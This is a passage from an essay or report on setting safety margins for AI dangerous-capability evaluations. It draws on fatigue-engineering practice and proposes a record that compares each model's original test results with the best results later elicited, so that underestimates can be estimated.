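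A developer can match the margin to the cost of the response. Closer monitoring and repeat tests cost little, so it makes sense to start them while a system is still well below the threshold. Withholding a release is expensive, so it needs a narrower margin based on better evidence. If a halt is the only available response, any dispute about the margin is also a dispute about whether to halt, and the developer has a strong incentive to choose favourable assumptions.

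It isn't safe to wait for a clear warning instead of setting a margin. In the pressure-only test of the Comet fuselage, Atkinson and colleagues found that about 90% of the available life was gone by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long. They could see such small cracks only because they knew where to look and had removed the paint. The first successful attack in ordinary use could likewise come late in a capability's growth, particularly if nobody is looking for it.

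### A record of past underestimates

Fatigue engineers could set scatter factors because they had results from thousands of specimens. An equivalent record for AI would compare each system's original test result with the best result anyone later obtained from the same system. Each entry would need the date, the software and token limit, the scoring rule and the effort put into elicitation. Evaluators could then use the record to estimate b and s_sys.

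The record has to keep improvements in elicitation separate from progress between models. A higher score from a newer model shows progress, while a higher score from the old model shows what the first test missed. Evaluators could keep old models available and retest them whenever better methods appear. Forecasts should go in a separate record, including METR's projection for April 2026 and AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

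The largest underestimate among 59 independent entries would cover at least 95% of future cases with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning that uses the best of 59 runs as a tolerance bound. The largest among ten would cover only 74% at the same confidence. At $168 a run, retesting 59 old models with twenty runs each would cost about $200,000, not counting the work of finding better set-ups. But models from the same developer share many weaknesses, so 59 models would count as fewer than 59 independent entries.

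The record would probably make the underestimates look too small, because the best later result is only a lower bound. It could also make them look too large if researchers mostly publish cases where a new method made a dramatic difference. To limit this second bias, evaluators should choose the models to retest in advance and include those that show no improvement. They should also record false alarms, such as systems that remained below the threshold after thorough retesting, because a record of underestimates alone could only justify wider margins.
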